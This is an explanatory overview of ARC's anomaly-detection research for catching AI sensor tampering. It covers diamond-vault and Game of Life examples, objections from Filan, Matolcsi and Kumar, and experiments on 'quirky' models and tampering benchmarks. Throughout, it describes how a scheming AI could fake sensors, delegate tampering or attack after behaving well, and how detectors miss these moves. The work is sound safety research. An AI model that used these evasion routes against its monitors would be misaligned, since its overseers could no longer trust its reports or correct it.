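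Filan raised a harder objection. If the AI is good at getting what it wants, then "the AI wanted the diamond to appear safe" explains both readings, so tampering has a common cause too. Xu replied that an explanation must be more detailed than that. The AI still had to manipulate one sensor and then the other, and the program may include the assumption that such manipulations never coincide. ARC's own example makes a similar argument. The program keeps the steps "the robber tampers, so the camera looks good" and "the robber tampers, so the pressure plate looks good", but drops the step in which tampering makes the two sensors agree. The tampering does have a common cause, but the trusted cases provide no reason to keep that cause's effect on the correlation in the program.

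Xu wasn't fully satisfied with this answer, because an AI might also have been trying to make the diamond appear safe in all the trusted cases. One idea was to start with an untrained AI, whose random actions could not fool all the sensors, and then check whether the diamond appears for the same reason when a trained AI is in charge.

The rule also depends on the sensors having separate connections to the diamond. Suppose a computer combines the camera and scale readings into a single status, which two screens display. The last common cause of what the screens show is now the status, not the diamond. A thief who changes the status can make both screens show "safe" through a step that the program can't drop, because every trusted case uses it, so the detector wouldn't flag the tampering. ARC's example avoids this by letting the diamond affect the camera and the pressure plate separately, and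 the predictor would have to represent them separately too.

### Finding gliders whatever made them

ARC's Game of Life example has the same difficulty. The scientists have an explanation for why sensor B so often fires 100 steps after sensor A, but it covers only gliders that form by chance at the start. Gliders can also come from a glider gun, a larger pattern that produces them one after another. These gliders travel like any others, but the detector flags them because the explanation doesn't cover them. That is correct for an anomaly detector, but the scientists wanted to detect gliders.

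Researchers can start by explaining why the sensors are correlated instead of how often the pattern occurs. Coincidences account for about 1% of the pattern's occurrences, but they don't add to the correlation, which measures only how much more often the pattern occurs than it would by chance.

The next step is to look for an explanation of why A and B are correlated in the trusted cases, why A fires in the new case, and why B fires in the new case, but not why the two fire as a connected pair. To cover the trusted cases, the explanation must include a general rule: if a glider passes A and meets nothing on the way, it reaches B 100 steps later. With a glider gun, explaining why B fires also requires saying that a glider passed A and met nothing. Together, these imply the whole pattern, so the case counts as a glider even though a gun produced it.

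If one glider sets off A and another sets off B, the explanation can cover each event without connecting them, and the detector raises an alarm. ARC hopes the detector will also raise an alarm when other patterns set off the two sensors, as long as those patterns account for only a tiny part of the correlation in the trusted cases.

Correlation is a property of many cases, so it isn't obvious what it means to explain "the correlation" in a single case. Xu avoids this problem by asking why both sensors are on together. ARC thought it could define the idea precisely for cumulant propagation, which carries averages, variances and similar statistics through a network layer by layer, but did not know whether that would work for explanations in general.

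The same idea would let an AI protect a familiar object in a new way. Suppose it must deliver the last surviving strawberry, and its plan involves a complicated military campaign to defend the convoy. In the trusted cases, a strawberry's colour, seeds, stem and flavour occur together. The detector checks whether they occur together on the plate for the usual reason, so a real strawberry passes however strange the campaign was.

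An atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry fails, as the manufactured strawberry did, because its features don't come from the evolutionary history that strawberries share. Christiano at first thought this was a fault but later decided it was the right result. If people ask an AI to move someone, it shouldn't kill that person and build a perfect copy at the destination. So "for any reason" covers new ways of keeping something safe, but not every new way of making it.

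ARC suggested two small tests for such methods. In one, a robot in a grid can push rocks and a diamond. The diamond rests on a pressure plate, and two cameras record the scene. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A model learns to predict the colours the cameras report and the weight on the plate. A good detector should pass plans that trap the robber and flag plans that put diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras and something of the right weight on the plate.

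The other test uses a 100 × 100 Game of Life grid with sensors 50 cells apart on the diagonal, where an agent can send in gliders from the edge. The detector has to distinguish one glider crossing both sensors from two gliders that happen to arrive at the right times. With such a detector, people could choose plans that clear the path and then send a single glider along it.

ARC expected an ordinary trained reporter to solve both tests, because nothing in them makes a human simulator easier to learn than a direct translator. The tests would still be useful because solving them by comparing mechanisms looks hard, and ARC thought such a solution would probably extend to more difficult cases.

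### New ways of looking

The rule lets the AI change how the diamond stays safe but not how people see it. Filan pointed out that a helpful AI would change both. Suppose two people watch the camera feeds to check that everyone is well. An AI that keeps them from falling ill, helps them concentrate or gets them to talk to each other more will make them better observers, and may also change how often they agree. Making electronics more reliable would similarly improve the cameras. These changes are all good, but they alter the part of the history that is supposed to remain normal.

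Xu's fallback is for people to design all improvements to the sensors, while the AI only protects them from outside threats. If the changes come slowly enough for people to check after each one that everyone is still alive, they can also retrain the AI on the new sensors. Xu was concerned about an upgrade that replaced all the cameras at once and left people with no readings they knew how to interpret. Xu had not worked this out and considered it mostly outside the scope of the research at that stage.

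### Tampering that stops halfway

By the time Matolcsi left ARC, its plan for new situations relied on a different property of tampering: unfinished tampering can make the sensors disagree, whereas an unfinished defence doesn't. Roger and colleagues rely on the same property, and Matolcsi thought the idea had grown out of the one in the 2022 appendix. The test is therefore to delete some of a plan's actions, have the predictor forecast the sensor readings, and raise an alarm if any deletion makes the forecast readings contradict each other.

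Xu's levers show how this would work, and two more plans show where it goes wrong.

| Plan | What the test deletes | Camera | Scale | Do they contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake both sensors with levers 4 and 5 | Lever 5 | Diamond | Nothing | Yes |
| Build the wall with levers 1, 2 and 3 | Any of the three | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Pay someone to fake both sensors | The payment | Nothing | Nothing | No |
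| Guard the diamond and both sensors against a thief who also tampers | The guards on the diamond and the scale | Nothing | Diamond | Yes |

The test misses tampering that the AI delegates. Matolcsi objected that an AI could hire people to tamper or build another AI to do it. The plan then has one important action, which is hiring the people or building the other AI. If the test deletes that action, nobody tampers and both sensors show the theft.

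As Matolcsi understood it, the reply was to delete parts of the explanation of why the plan works, not parts of the plan itself. That explanation would have to include both "the hired people will fake the camera" and "the hired people will fake the scale", and deleting either one would make the readings disagree. Matolcsi was not convinced. As with the shop that keeps its shelves full, the only short explanation may be that the hired people are competent and have a goal. That explanation need not mention the camera and the scale separately.

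Matolcsi also had no idea whether the predicted readings would become incoherent if the test deleted something more basic from the explanation, such as "gravity is constant". An honest defence works partly because of that fact. The rule in the 2022 appendix might prevent this deletion, since the trusted cases depend on gravity too and the program has to account for nearly all of them. But nobody has shown how to combine that rule with the newer test.

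In 2026, Christiano replied to a related point about AIs that build other AIs. If an AI builds a successor, both people and the AI will be uncertain whether the successor shares their aims. ARC's methods are meant to align the current kind of AI system, and ARC doesn't promise that every later system will be aligned. It would help AI researchers with this problem the same way it would help human researchers, by developing techniques they could use. This reply reduces what ARC claims to achieve, but the test still doesn't catch a hired tamperer.

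The fourth plan in the table gives a false alarm, because an unfinished defence of the sensors looks like unfinished tampering. When only the camera is still guarded, the thief fakes the scale's reading while the camera correctly shows an empty pedestal. ARC acknowledged this weakness, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. This case would probably be common, since any thief clever enough to require a new defence might also think of tampering with the cameras.

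There may also be too many possible deletions to check. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a billion for 30 actions. Matolcsi mentioned this problem for completeness but expected an efficient search to get around it. Deleting one action at a time takes only n forecasts and exposes levers 4 and 5. This would fail against a planner that prepared a backup for each fake, because deleting any one action would then leave both readings unchanged.

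Matolcsi was more troubled that nobody knew what an algorithm for any of this would look like. If the AI wrote its plans in English, developers could delete half the sentences and run the predictor again. But the proposal is for plans that no person can read, so developers would need a principled way to decide what counts as one part. Heuristic explanations might provide this, but Matolcsi never saw a concrete account of how. Matolcsi thought that ARC had added the idea after realising that its original detector would fail in new situations.

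Matolcsi was more hopeful about a cruder version that doesn't need such explanations. Researchers can delete or alter parts of a model's input at random, or add noise to its activations, and look for signs of tampering in the output. Some call this "getting the AI drunk". Matolcsi considered it very promising but saw little connection to the rest of ARC's programme.

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) put triangulation aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like. Christiano told Vaniver that he was more confident in the choice of research problem than in this strategy, and doubted that anyone could say much about new situations before solving the simpler case where new inputs resemble the trusted ones. Xu told Filan in 2023 that most likely none of it would work, but also thought that a detector that worked on familiar situations would probably work on new ones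 too, because there seemed to be many ways to approach that problem. In ARC's 2026 overview, a researcher wrote that they could not begin to say how such a detector would work and had the impression that nobody else there could either, though many colleagues were still optimistic that one is possible.

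## Does the translation problem return through the choice of what counts as normal?

Even a detector that makes no allowance for new defences needs a standard of normality. People choose the trusted cases, and the detector also needs rules for what an explanation may contain, how detailed it should be and how to measure distance from normal. If making any of these choices required people to know what the predictor's internal variables mean, the translation problem would return.

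### Who can vouch for the trusted cases?

To assemble a trusted set, people have to judge that nobody tampered with the sensors in its cases. Developers who train a reporter have to make the same judgment when they label their data, so using an anomaly detector requires no extra judgment from people.

The detector is also less sensitive to labeling mistakes. Suppose people label the diamond safe in 10,000 cases but miss a theft in five of them. A human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a direct translator matches only 9,995, so the mistakes push training towards the simulator. The ε procedure can tolerate these mistakes if ε = 0.001, because they make up only 0.0005 of the cases. The program can then drop whatever produced them, and it will still flag a later theft of the same kind.

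This tolerance ends once the share of tampering exceeds ε. To be 95% confident that the share doesn't exceed 0.001, people would have to audit about 3,000 randomly chosen cases and find no tampering. Even then, they would rule out only tampering that an audit can reveal. If a trick defeats every check and makes up more than ε of the cases, the detector will treat it as normal from then on.

In the interview with Filan, Xu assumed a clean set but acknowledged that this assumption was debatable. If an AI has always been trying to make the diamond look safe, its motive gives people no reason to trust the cases it produced. Xu did not quite know how people could tell that such a set was clean.

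Xu's suggestion of starting from an untrained policy (the part of an AI that selects actions) would make this judgment easier. Developers would only have to decide whether an AI that acts at random could have carried out a deception, rather than whether a capable AI was honest. They can do that without interpreting either AI's network.

The suggestion has gaps. An untrained policy won't fool the cameras, but a thief still might, so people have to keep thieves out while they collect the cases. The policy also never defends anything, so its cases include only nights when nothing happens, and every competent defence will look new. Developers could gradually add cases from a series of partly trained policies to the trusted set, but as Xu noted, they would still need to know at some stage that the policy wasn't hacking the sensors.

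Xu thought the problem was simpler for a predictor, because it takes no actions and people can choose the plans for the trusted cases themselves. Filan pointed out that a system that appears to be a predictor might be trying to fool its developers. Xu agreed that assuming a harmless predictor was unrealistic in many cases. Matolcsi doubts that any set of trusted cases could be varied enough to prevent false alarms and still contain no misbehaviour by the AI.

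### Could every good explanation also cover a theft?

Kumar and Varma objected that the predictor's own version of object permanence might still hold during a theft. The owner cares about the explanation in terms of the world, but the detector has only the one in terms of the predictor's circuits. Kumar called these φ and π, respectively, in the discussion under ARC's proposal.

Christiano replied that the detector doesn't depend on a single explanation, because it tests every sub-explanation of π that accounts for nearly all of the trusted behaviour. An explanation that covers both the trusted cases and the theft therefore does no harm by itself. Kumar's scenario requires every adequate explanation to cover the theft.

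To judge this condition, suppose the predictor copies the diamond from one frame to the next unless something touches it, and a robber swaps in a fake.

- If the predictor registers the swap, the copying rule no longer applies and some other part of the computation draws the fake. A sub-explanation without that part fails, and the detector raises an alarm.
- If the predictor doesn't register the swap, the copying rule still applies and there is no alarm. But the predictor then contains no information about the theft, and its forecast is right only because the fake is good. A perfect reporter could not have revealed the theft either.

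Retraining wouldn't help in the second case, because a flawless fake leaves no forecast error to correct. A detector therefore can't protect the owner from thefts that the predictor has missed.

Kumar also asked whether ARC was assuming that the explanation would contain a recognisable model of the world that people could judge to be good. That assumption would have brought back the translation problem. Christiano said that ARC was not making it and did not expect explanations to use human models at all. ARC does require an explanation to cover which activations are correlated and why this produces the forecasts, so a bare assertion that the predictor works is not enough.

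Kumar raised a similar point by asking whether the scientists in the Alignment Research Center's glider example ever need to learn the rules of the Game of Life. Christiano answered that they know how their model works, in the sense that they can examine its steps, but they don't need to know what those steps correspond to in the world. A program has to examine the model's internals even if the scientists never do.

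Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, saw a possible regress. If a second AI has to judge whether the first is reasoning in its usual way, a third may have to judge the second. Christiano answered that no second AI makes this judgment. A program searches for an explanation, then for a part of it that covers the trusted cases but not the new one. He placed both searches in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. People could then verify a result without trusting whatever produced it.

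Christiano also replied to Kumar's claim that the approach can't be refuted by listing steps that could visibly fail. ARC might find no suitable notion of explanation, no way to test whether an explanation applies to a given input, no way to limit the sub-explanations enough to prevent false alarms, or no efficient search. On this account, Kumar's objection is really that nobody can assess the plan's last step before seeing how the first turns out.

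ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* returns to the weak test for primes that Carmichael numbers also pass to show what a successful counterexample would look like. Suppose people know only this test and use the word "prime" to explain why numbers pass it. They ask an AI for a number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. If they ask for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3, no prime qualifies, so any number the search finds will be an impostor such as 561. Similarly, a planner told to produce footage of smiling people might choose tampering if that was easier than making people happy. The situation would be hopeless if no fast method could distinguish the two causes.

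There is a fast way to tell primes from the composite numbers that pass the weak test. The number 561 passes, because dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 also leaves 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. When n is prime, the only such roots are 1 and n − 1, so 561 is not prime. However, there is no obvious automatic way to get from the weak test to this stronger one, and people knew the weak test for many years before anyone found the stronger one. Similarly, a network might learn two ways to produce a forecast, with no known search able to find a test that distinguishes them.

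The article gives a guess of about 20% for the chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be separated" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. That is low for a central premise, but translation would not help the owner if the premise failed. If no efficient program can recognise tampering, training can't produce an honest reporter, and people who inspected the network would face the same limit.

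ARC also admits that the claim is hard to test without a definition of "distinct". If someone found two mechanisms that no program could separate, a defender could say they were never distinct. Kumar's charge therefore still has some force against this premise, although a formal definition would answer it.

### When the usual mechanism is a human simulator

So far the output to be explained has been a camera image, but it could also be a human judgment. The SmartVault's developers train a model to imitate people's judgments of the footage, and an AI that runs a company might contain a component that predicts what an auditor will conclude. This component predicts what a person would believe after seeing the documents, and it does so in the same way whether the case is trusted or the documents are forged. A search for the usual mechanism could therefore find a human simulator, which would be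 working normally in every case of fraud.

Removing the labels makes it harder to notice when a mechanism follows the auditor's opinion instead of the company's conduct. A researcher who could read the mechanism might see features that concern people's beliefs and become suspicious, but a program that compares unlabelled steps has no basis for favouring one mechanism over the other.

As with the vault, part of the remedy is to start the explanation further back than the verdict. If the model also predicts the documents, an explanation that begins with the company's actions will fail when somebody forges the documents. But a network that learned only to match documents with verdicts may not represent anything behind the documents. It would then use the same mechanism for honest and dishonest cases, so there would be no change to detect.

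This problem is less serious if people can establish the truth about any case with enough effort. They can then build a trusted set that includes nearly every harmless mechanism and flag whatever falls outside it. The detector could catch rare, dangerous departures, such as an AI that suddenly turns on its owners, without having to generalize from easy cases to harder ones.

If people can't check some cases, the detector must generalise from the easy ones, and comparing mechanisms doesn't guarantee that it will do so as intended. One possible addition is interpretability, with people inspecting the mechanism to rule out a human simulator. This is still translation, but on a smaller scale, because they only need to learn whether the mechanism tracks the state of the vault or an onlooker's beliefs about it. The other is an assumption about how tampering differs from honest success, such as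 ARC's idea of tracing two sensors back to the latest cause they share. This doesn't require names for anything inside the model, but it only works if real networks have the assumed structure, and there is no proof that they do.

### How much detail should the explanation have?

If an AI plans to attack on day 50, a detector can flag it because its date check had always come out negative in training. But if all the training cases date from before 2024 and the model's computation uses the year, a value that was constant throughout training will also change for the first time in January 2024. A detector that flags every such change will then raise a false alarm. Filan mentioned Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose users insisted that the year was 2023, which users had never said in its training. A fact like the current year can affect many of a model's answers.

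Xu hoped that models would still handle most new inputs with their usual mechanisms. A model that has learned to add can use the same algorithm on larger numbers than it has seen. An AI journalist still uses its usual mechanism when it reports an unprecedented coup in Russia by describing what its cameras show. If it starts inventing the news, it has switched to another mechanism.

Filan then replaced the journalist with an AI that commands the Russian army during the coup. The AI faces a problem unlike any it has met, and only its most general principles of reasoning stay the same. But at that level of generality, an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over also does nothing new when it finally acts. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

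Matolcsi makes the same point about a schemer, an AI that behaves well only to gain power later. At any time, it does whatever best serves its long-term aim, whether that is good behaviour or betrayal. It might also have carried out small acts of subversion that nobody noticed in the trusted cases, in which case an open attack would have a precedent.

The table compares three descriptions of why a scheming AI behaved well in training.

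| Description of the trusted cases | Attack on day 50 | Harmless work in a new year |
|---|---|---|
| "It does whatever serves its long-term aim" | Same | Same |
| "It finds that it can't yet succeed, so it cooperates" | Different | Same |
| "It finds that it can't yet succeed, and the year is before 2024" | Different | Different |

People want the verdicts in the middle row. The question is whether a general rule could lead to that level of detail or somebody would have to choose it.

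A good argument against the first description uses no human labels. "It does whatever serves its aim" explains the AI's outputs only if we add that honest answers served that aim because an attack would have failed. ARC's 2022 proposal makes the argument in terms of what causes the outputs to vary. In the trusted cases, a scheming AI's decision to answer honestly stays fixed, and its answers differ because its beliefs about the world differ. In the attack, the decision itself changes, so the output has a different cause even though the same parts of the network may be active.

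The third description is too detailed, and the choice of output helps to exclude it. The detector only has to explain a property such as "the diamond appears safe", not everything the model does. A program can hold the year at its old value and check whether the rest of the computation still leads to that property. If it does, the usual explanation covers the case even though the year has changed. This won't prevent every false alarm, since a vault whose doors open on a timetable does depend on the date.

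These arguments make it plausible that a suitable level of detail exists, but they don't show that one always does. Matolcsi never understood why ARC believes there must be a line that separates every betrayal from past cases without also flagging much harmless novelty. If no general rule provides that line, people will have to decide which changes matter. They would want to count "an attack would now succeed" but not "it is now 2024", and they can't sort unlabelled steps this way without finding out what the steps mean.

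### The choice of coordinates

Many practical detectors don't use explanations. They estimate how common different inputs or activations are in the trusted set, then flag new cases that fall where trusted cases are sparse. For continuous quantities, they estimate probability density, which measures how tightly cases cluster around a value. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that density-based verdicts depend on how one chooses to represent the data.

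Suppose a quantity x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so a rule that flags densities below 1 flags nothing. Recording y = x² instead loses no information, because x is the square root of y. But squaring compresses the lower half of the range and stretches the upper half, which changes the density. At each point, the new density is the old one divided by the slope of x², which is 2x. A third way of recording the same quantity stretches the lower end instead.

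| What is recorded | Density for a case with value x | Cases with density below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | None |
| y = x² | 1/(2x) | All with x above 0.5 |
| z = 1 − (1 − x)² | 1/(2(1 − x)) | All with x below 0.5 |

For the same cases, the rule flags none, one half or the other half, depending on which variable it uses. Changing the threshold doesn't remove the problem. If the rule flags the 5% of cases with the lowest density, it picks those with x above 0.95 when it uses y, and those with x below 0.05 when it uses z.

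Le Lan and Dinh show that this problem extends far beyond one curve. Under weak conditions, some reversible change of coordinates spreads any distribution out evenly, so that no case has a lower density than another. Other changes can give the cases almost any ranking, including the reverse of the original. The detector fails even with the exact density, so more data won't help. A refinement that looks for cases of typical density instead of high density fails too. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example in which a change of variables makes the ordinary events line up closely with the anomalous ones, so a search for sparse regions misses the anomalies.

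Le Lan and Dinh propose that, given unlimited data, whether a case is anomalous should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. Density methods violate this principle. They work when the chosen coordinates happen to place harmless cases close together and bad ones far from them. Le Lan and Dinh want researchers to state this assumption about the problem.

Some detectors measure the density of a network's activations, which depends on the coordinates used. A linear change of coordinates, such as a change of units, multiplies every density by the same number and so preserves their order, but a nonlinear change can alter it. Two networks could produce identical forecasts from activations related by a curve like y = x², and a density detector might still flag different cases in each. Such a detector can run without anyone interpreting the activations, but what it counts as unusual depends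 on the coordinates that training happened to produce, and these may not separate honest forecasts from tampered ones.

The result doesn't directly affect detectors based on explanations, because they check whether a forecast follows from the usual steps, not how sparse the region around it is. Rewriting a step in terms of y instead of x changes the formula but not whether the step holds. However, these detectors do depend on how the explanation is divided.

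### Letting a slow model define normal

ARC often works on a simpler problem called Safe Distillation, which avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly. It assumes a trusted model T that gives reliable answers but needs a very long chain of written reasoning to reach them. Developers train a stronger model U to solve the same tasks much faster. U might be a schemer that answers well only until it recognises that training is over. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would have given. The detector has to find these cases in about the time U takes, which rules out running T.

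This is possible in principle, because U has learned to solve the same problems, and the right answer may still be present somewhere in its computation when it deliberately gives a wrong one. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a closely related assumption, that T has enough time to classify each of U's actions as catastrophic or not. ARC thought that somebody might actually build such a T, but mainly hoped to learn from the simpler problem and later drop the assumption.

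The simpler problem has a clear right answer, but it still depends on human concepts through T. People no longer have to define an anomaly, but they do have to trust T's verdicts, and T has to apply the word "catastrophe" as people would. If T judges the SmartVault by its footage alone, it is a human simulator with more time, and it will approve a theft that leaves perfect footage however long it reasons. To catch that theft, T needs some other information about what happened, and getting that information is the problem ELK was meant to solve.

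Matolcsi doubted that even a perfect T would help, because nobody had a concrete plan for using it. The vague idea was to find circuits in U that play the same role as steps in T's reasoning, then read the trustworthy answer from those circuits. In Matolcsi's counterexample, T plays chess by searching every possible continuation, which takes exponential time, while U is a strong network that picks a move at once. They often choose the same move, but there is no reason to expect anything in U's activations to match T's search.

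Matolcsi thought less extreme cases were almost as bad. U might answer in a single pass through its network, while T writes out pages of reasoning. If both can also search the web or consult people, why they agree depends partly on what is on the web and how people behave, so analyzing the two networks alone can't fully explain it. Matolcsi concluded that ARC would have to learn what is normal from examples after all, and considered this unfortunate because most of ARC's theoretical work at the time assumed a slow judge.

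The plan to match U's circuits with T's steps is also a form of ontology identification, with T in place of the human. If U and T represent the world in different terms, matching them requires a map between those terms. A search that rewards agreement on easy cases could return the wrong map, for the same reasons that reporters were hard to train. T's reasoning may be easier to read than a human brain, but anomaly detection was supposed to make such a map unnecessary.

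If the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) newer plan to explain everything in a purely computational system succeeds, nobody has to match U with T to decide where the effort should go. For example, ARC wants to predict how much less likely a chess program is to win once it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing out games. The plan still doesn't settle which outcomes are good. ARC's 2026 overview lists "something to align to" among the ingredients its programme requires, meaning a mathematically well-defined function, possibly too slow to use, that scores a model's outputs or states of the world. The overview describes this as the most neglected part of the agenda.

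According to the same overview, anomaly detection might help supply that function because it could distinguish a world that looks good from one where somebody hacked the cameras. But the detector needs a standard of normality, which may itself depend on a detector. This isn't necessarily circular, but the process has to start with human judgment. People could begin with a few sensors and simple cases that they can check themselves, then use the resulting detector to check harder ones.

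### What people still have to specify

The scientists in the glider example choose which pattern to explain and how much of the correlation an explanation must cover, say 99.9%. They never describe a glider, yet these two choices settle questions about gliders that they have not considered. Suppose a glider hits some debris and begins to fall apart, then hits a second piece that restores it, and it reaches B on time. It will count as a glider only if such double collisions are too common in the trusted cases for an explanation to omit them and still meet the threshold.

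The choice of observations matters just as much. Under ARC's approach to recognising strawberries, a berry from a plant with an artificially copied strawberry genome would not count as a strawberry, because its genes match for an unusual reason, though many people would happily eat it. If a robot picks a strawberry, crushes it on the way and rebuilds it perfectly, whether the result counts depends on whether the crushed fruit would have counted under the chosen observations, and ARC leaves that decision to people.

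Developers even have to decide what a sensor reading is. If it means whatever number ends up in a certain database, an AI that seized the data centre could write the number itself. Developers may intend "what the camera recorded" without noticing that this can differ from the number in the database.

The table separates decisions of this kind from those that might require an understanding of the model.

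| What has to be settled | Do people need their own concepts? | Do they need to know what the model's variables mean? |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases are free of tampering | Yes | No |
| Which pattern in the outputs matters | Yes | No |
| How rare tampering is in the trusted set | Yes | No |
| Which steps in the model produce the pattern | No | No, if a program can find them |
| How finely to divide those steps | No, if a general rule works | Yes, if people must choose the division themselves |
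| Whether the mechanism follows the vault or an onlooker's beliefs | Yes | Yes, unless the structure of the sensors settles it |

The translation problem could return in the last two rows. ARC hopes to fill both with general rules, one for dividing explanations and one for finding the cause that several sensors share, but it has not yet worked out either rule for the networks people actually train.

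## What have experiments with detectors shown?

ARC has not built its detector, because it can't yet find explanations of trained networks. Other researchers have tested simpler detectors, mostly on networks with a deliberately planted unusual behaviour, so they knew which cases a detector should flag. These tests can show whether a detector works without human concepts. They can show whether it works on a network whose concepts differ from ours only if the tested network has such concepts.

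Most of the studies report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Researchers like this measure because they don't have to choose a threshold for alarms, but detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in usefulness. For example, detector A might score 95% of anomalies above every normal case and the other 5% below every normal case, while detector B scores every anomaly above 95% of normal cases and below the remaining 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. Detector A can catch 95% of anomalies without a false alarm, but B catches nothing until it flags 5% of normal cases, which is far too many when tampering is rare.

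### Quirks and fake diamonds

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, but follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. In the addition questions, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 14 = 36.

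The trusted set consisted of Alice's cases from the easiest quarter of the questions. The detector then had to tell Bob's cases from Alice's in the hardest quarter. Since both were harder than anything in the trusted set, a detector that only noticed difficulty would fail. The detector had three steps:

1. At each layer of the network, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) estimates how likely the statement is to be true.
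2. A program joins the estimates from all layers into one vector x, and computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors on the trusted set.
3. The score of a new case is its Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)). This measures how far x lies from the trusted mean, relative to how much trusted cases vary in that direction.

The two best kinds of probe averaged an AUROC of 0.95 over eleven datasets. One scored above 0.99 on eight datasets and between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other three, where the models behaved much the same whether acting as Bob or as Alice.

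Human concepts entered this detector through its features, which were all estimates of truth from probes trained on statements labeled true or false. The labels didn't settle what a probe had learned, because in Alice's cases a statement is true exactly when the model will say it is true. That ambiguity is the central difficulty for a reporter, but it may have helped the detector. In Bob's cases, probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's answer. Such a disagreement between layers would look unusual compared with the trusted set.

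Mallen and colleagues also tried two kinds of probe that need almost no labels. Both search for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Labels only determine which end of that direction means "true", and swapping the ends doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance. The detectors built on these probes scored 0.90 and 0.91. People still had to supply two opposite answers to each question, but they didn't have to mark which was right.

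Roger and colleagues built four datasets for detecting measurement tampering, including a miniature SmartVault. Each case is a short Python program whose vault is a list containing a Diamond object. A protector and a robber run code that may change the vault. Three measurements then check how shiny and how hard its contents are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one example of tampering, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector's code has rigged the other two measurements.

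The trusted set has 5,000 programs that use only 29 simple kinds of action, none of which can lead to tampering. The untrusted set has 20,000 programs that also use 76 harder kinds. In 40% of the untrusted programs the diamond is there and all measurements look good, and in 10% all measurements look good although the diamond is gone. Detectors have to tell these two groups apart without true labels for any untrusted program. One technique trains a probe to distinguish trusted cases from cases where the measurements contradict each other, and the probe sometimes also recognises tampering that makes all measurements look good.

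To estimate the best achievable performance, Roger and colleagues trained a model on the true labels, which the detectors were not given. Their best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of this model. On the diamond programs, the task was easy for a model trained on those labels. The information was therefore available to the model, and the difficulty was extracting it without labels from the hard cases.

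The untrusted programs include unfamiliar actions that leave the diamond safe, so this benchmark partly tests whether a detector can tolerate new defences. The final scoring excludes programs where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without the diamond. Xu's plan with all five levers is an example. Roger and colleagues reason that a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering would disagree about such programs, but that either detector would remove the incentive to tamper.

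Another dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. In some, the AI fakes the bank's website to fool an auditor, while in others it really earns the money through hacking or forgery, so a detector that reacts to shady language will fail. In both datasets, people named the outcome they cared about, "diamond" or "profit", and the language models had learned from text where people use those words.

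### New names for Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, the research group that created the quirky models, noted that a detector could get a perfect score on them just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced each name with sixteen names. The trusted set used four of the names that replaced "Alice", and the test used the other twelve along with twelve that replaced "Bob". Detection became harder on many datasets, often much harder, and easier on only one.

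Johnston and colleagues then compared many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors used the activations directly. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's odds of answering "Yes" rather than "No" would change if one part of the network produced its average output instead of its actual one. Attribution patching is closer to ARC's idea because it concerns what produces the answer. The anomaly scores included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. The table gives the average AUROC over the datasets.

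| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, compared across the whole test set | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Probe trained to recognise common misconceptions | 0.642 | Not reported |

The detectors in the first three rows score each case separately and don't require naming anything inside the network. The fourth uses all the test cases at once, so it can detect when many of them deviate in the same direction. This helps when a model has a single quirk that appears repeatedly, but would help less against a tampering plan that occurs once. The misconception probe, which relies most openly on a human concept, performed worst of the five.

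The scores behind these averages varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task had an AUROC close to 1 on both models. On questions about whether a review is positive, the average over all detectors was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, about as good as guessing. No detector worked on all models and tasks. The arithmetic scores are also high partly because researchers could see which layer and score worked best, which an operator without known anomalies couldn't do.

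Some of the failures had causes other than the detectors. EleutherAI reported that Llama had not properly learned the two behaviours on three of the datasets, which left little to detect. On the science questions, over 99% of the easy statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false, so even Alice's hard cases differed sharply from the trusted set. But Llama did learn the quirk for city populations and for reviews, and detectors still did poorly on both.

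Johnston and colleagues also separately scored the questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. A mechanistic detector should flag Bob here too, since the model reaches the answer in a different way. Using the local outlier factor on Mistral's activations, the detector scored 0.841 on these questions and 0.807 on the rest. This is encouraging, but the detector may have picked up the model's representation of whether a name is Alice-like or Bob-like instead of the faulty rule. The model needs that representation to choose how to behave.

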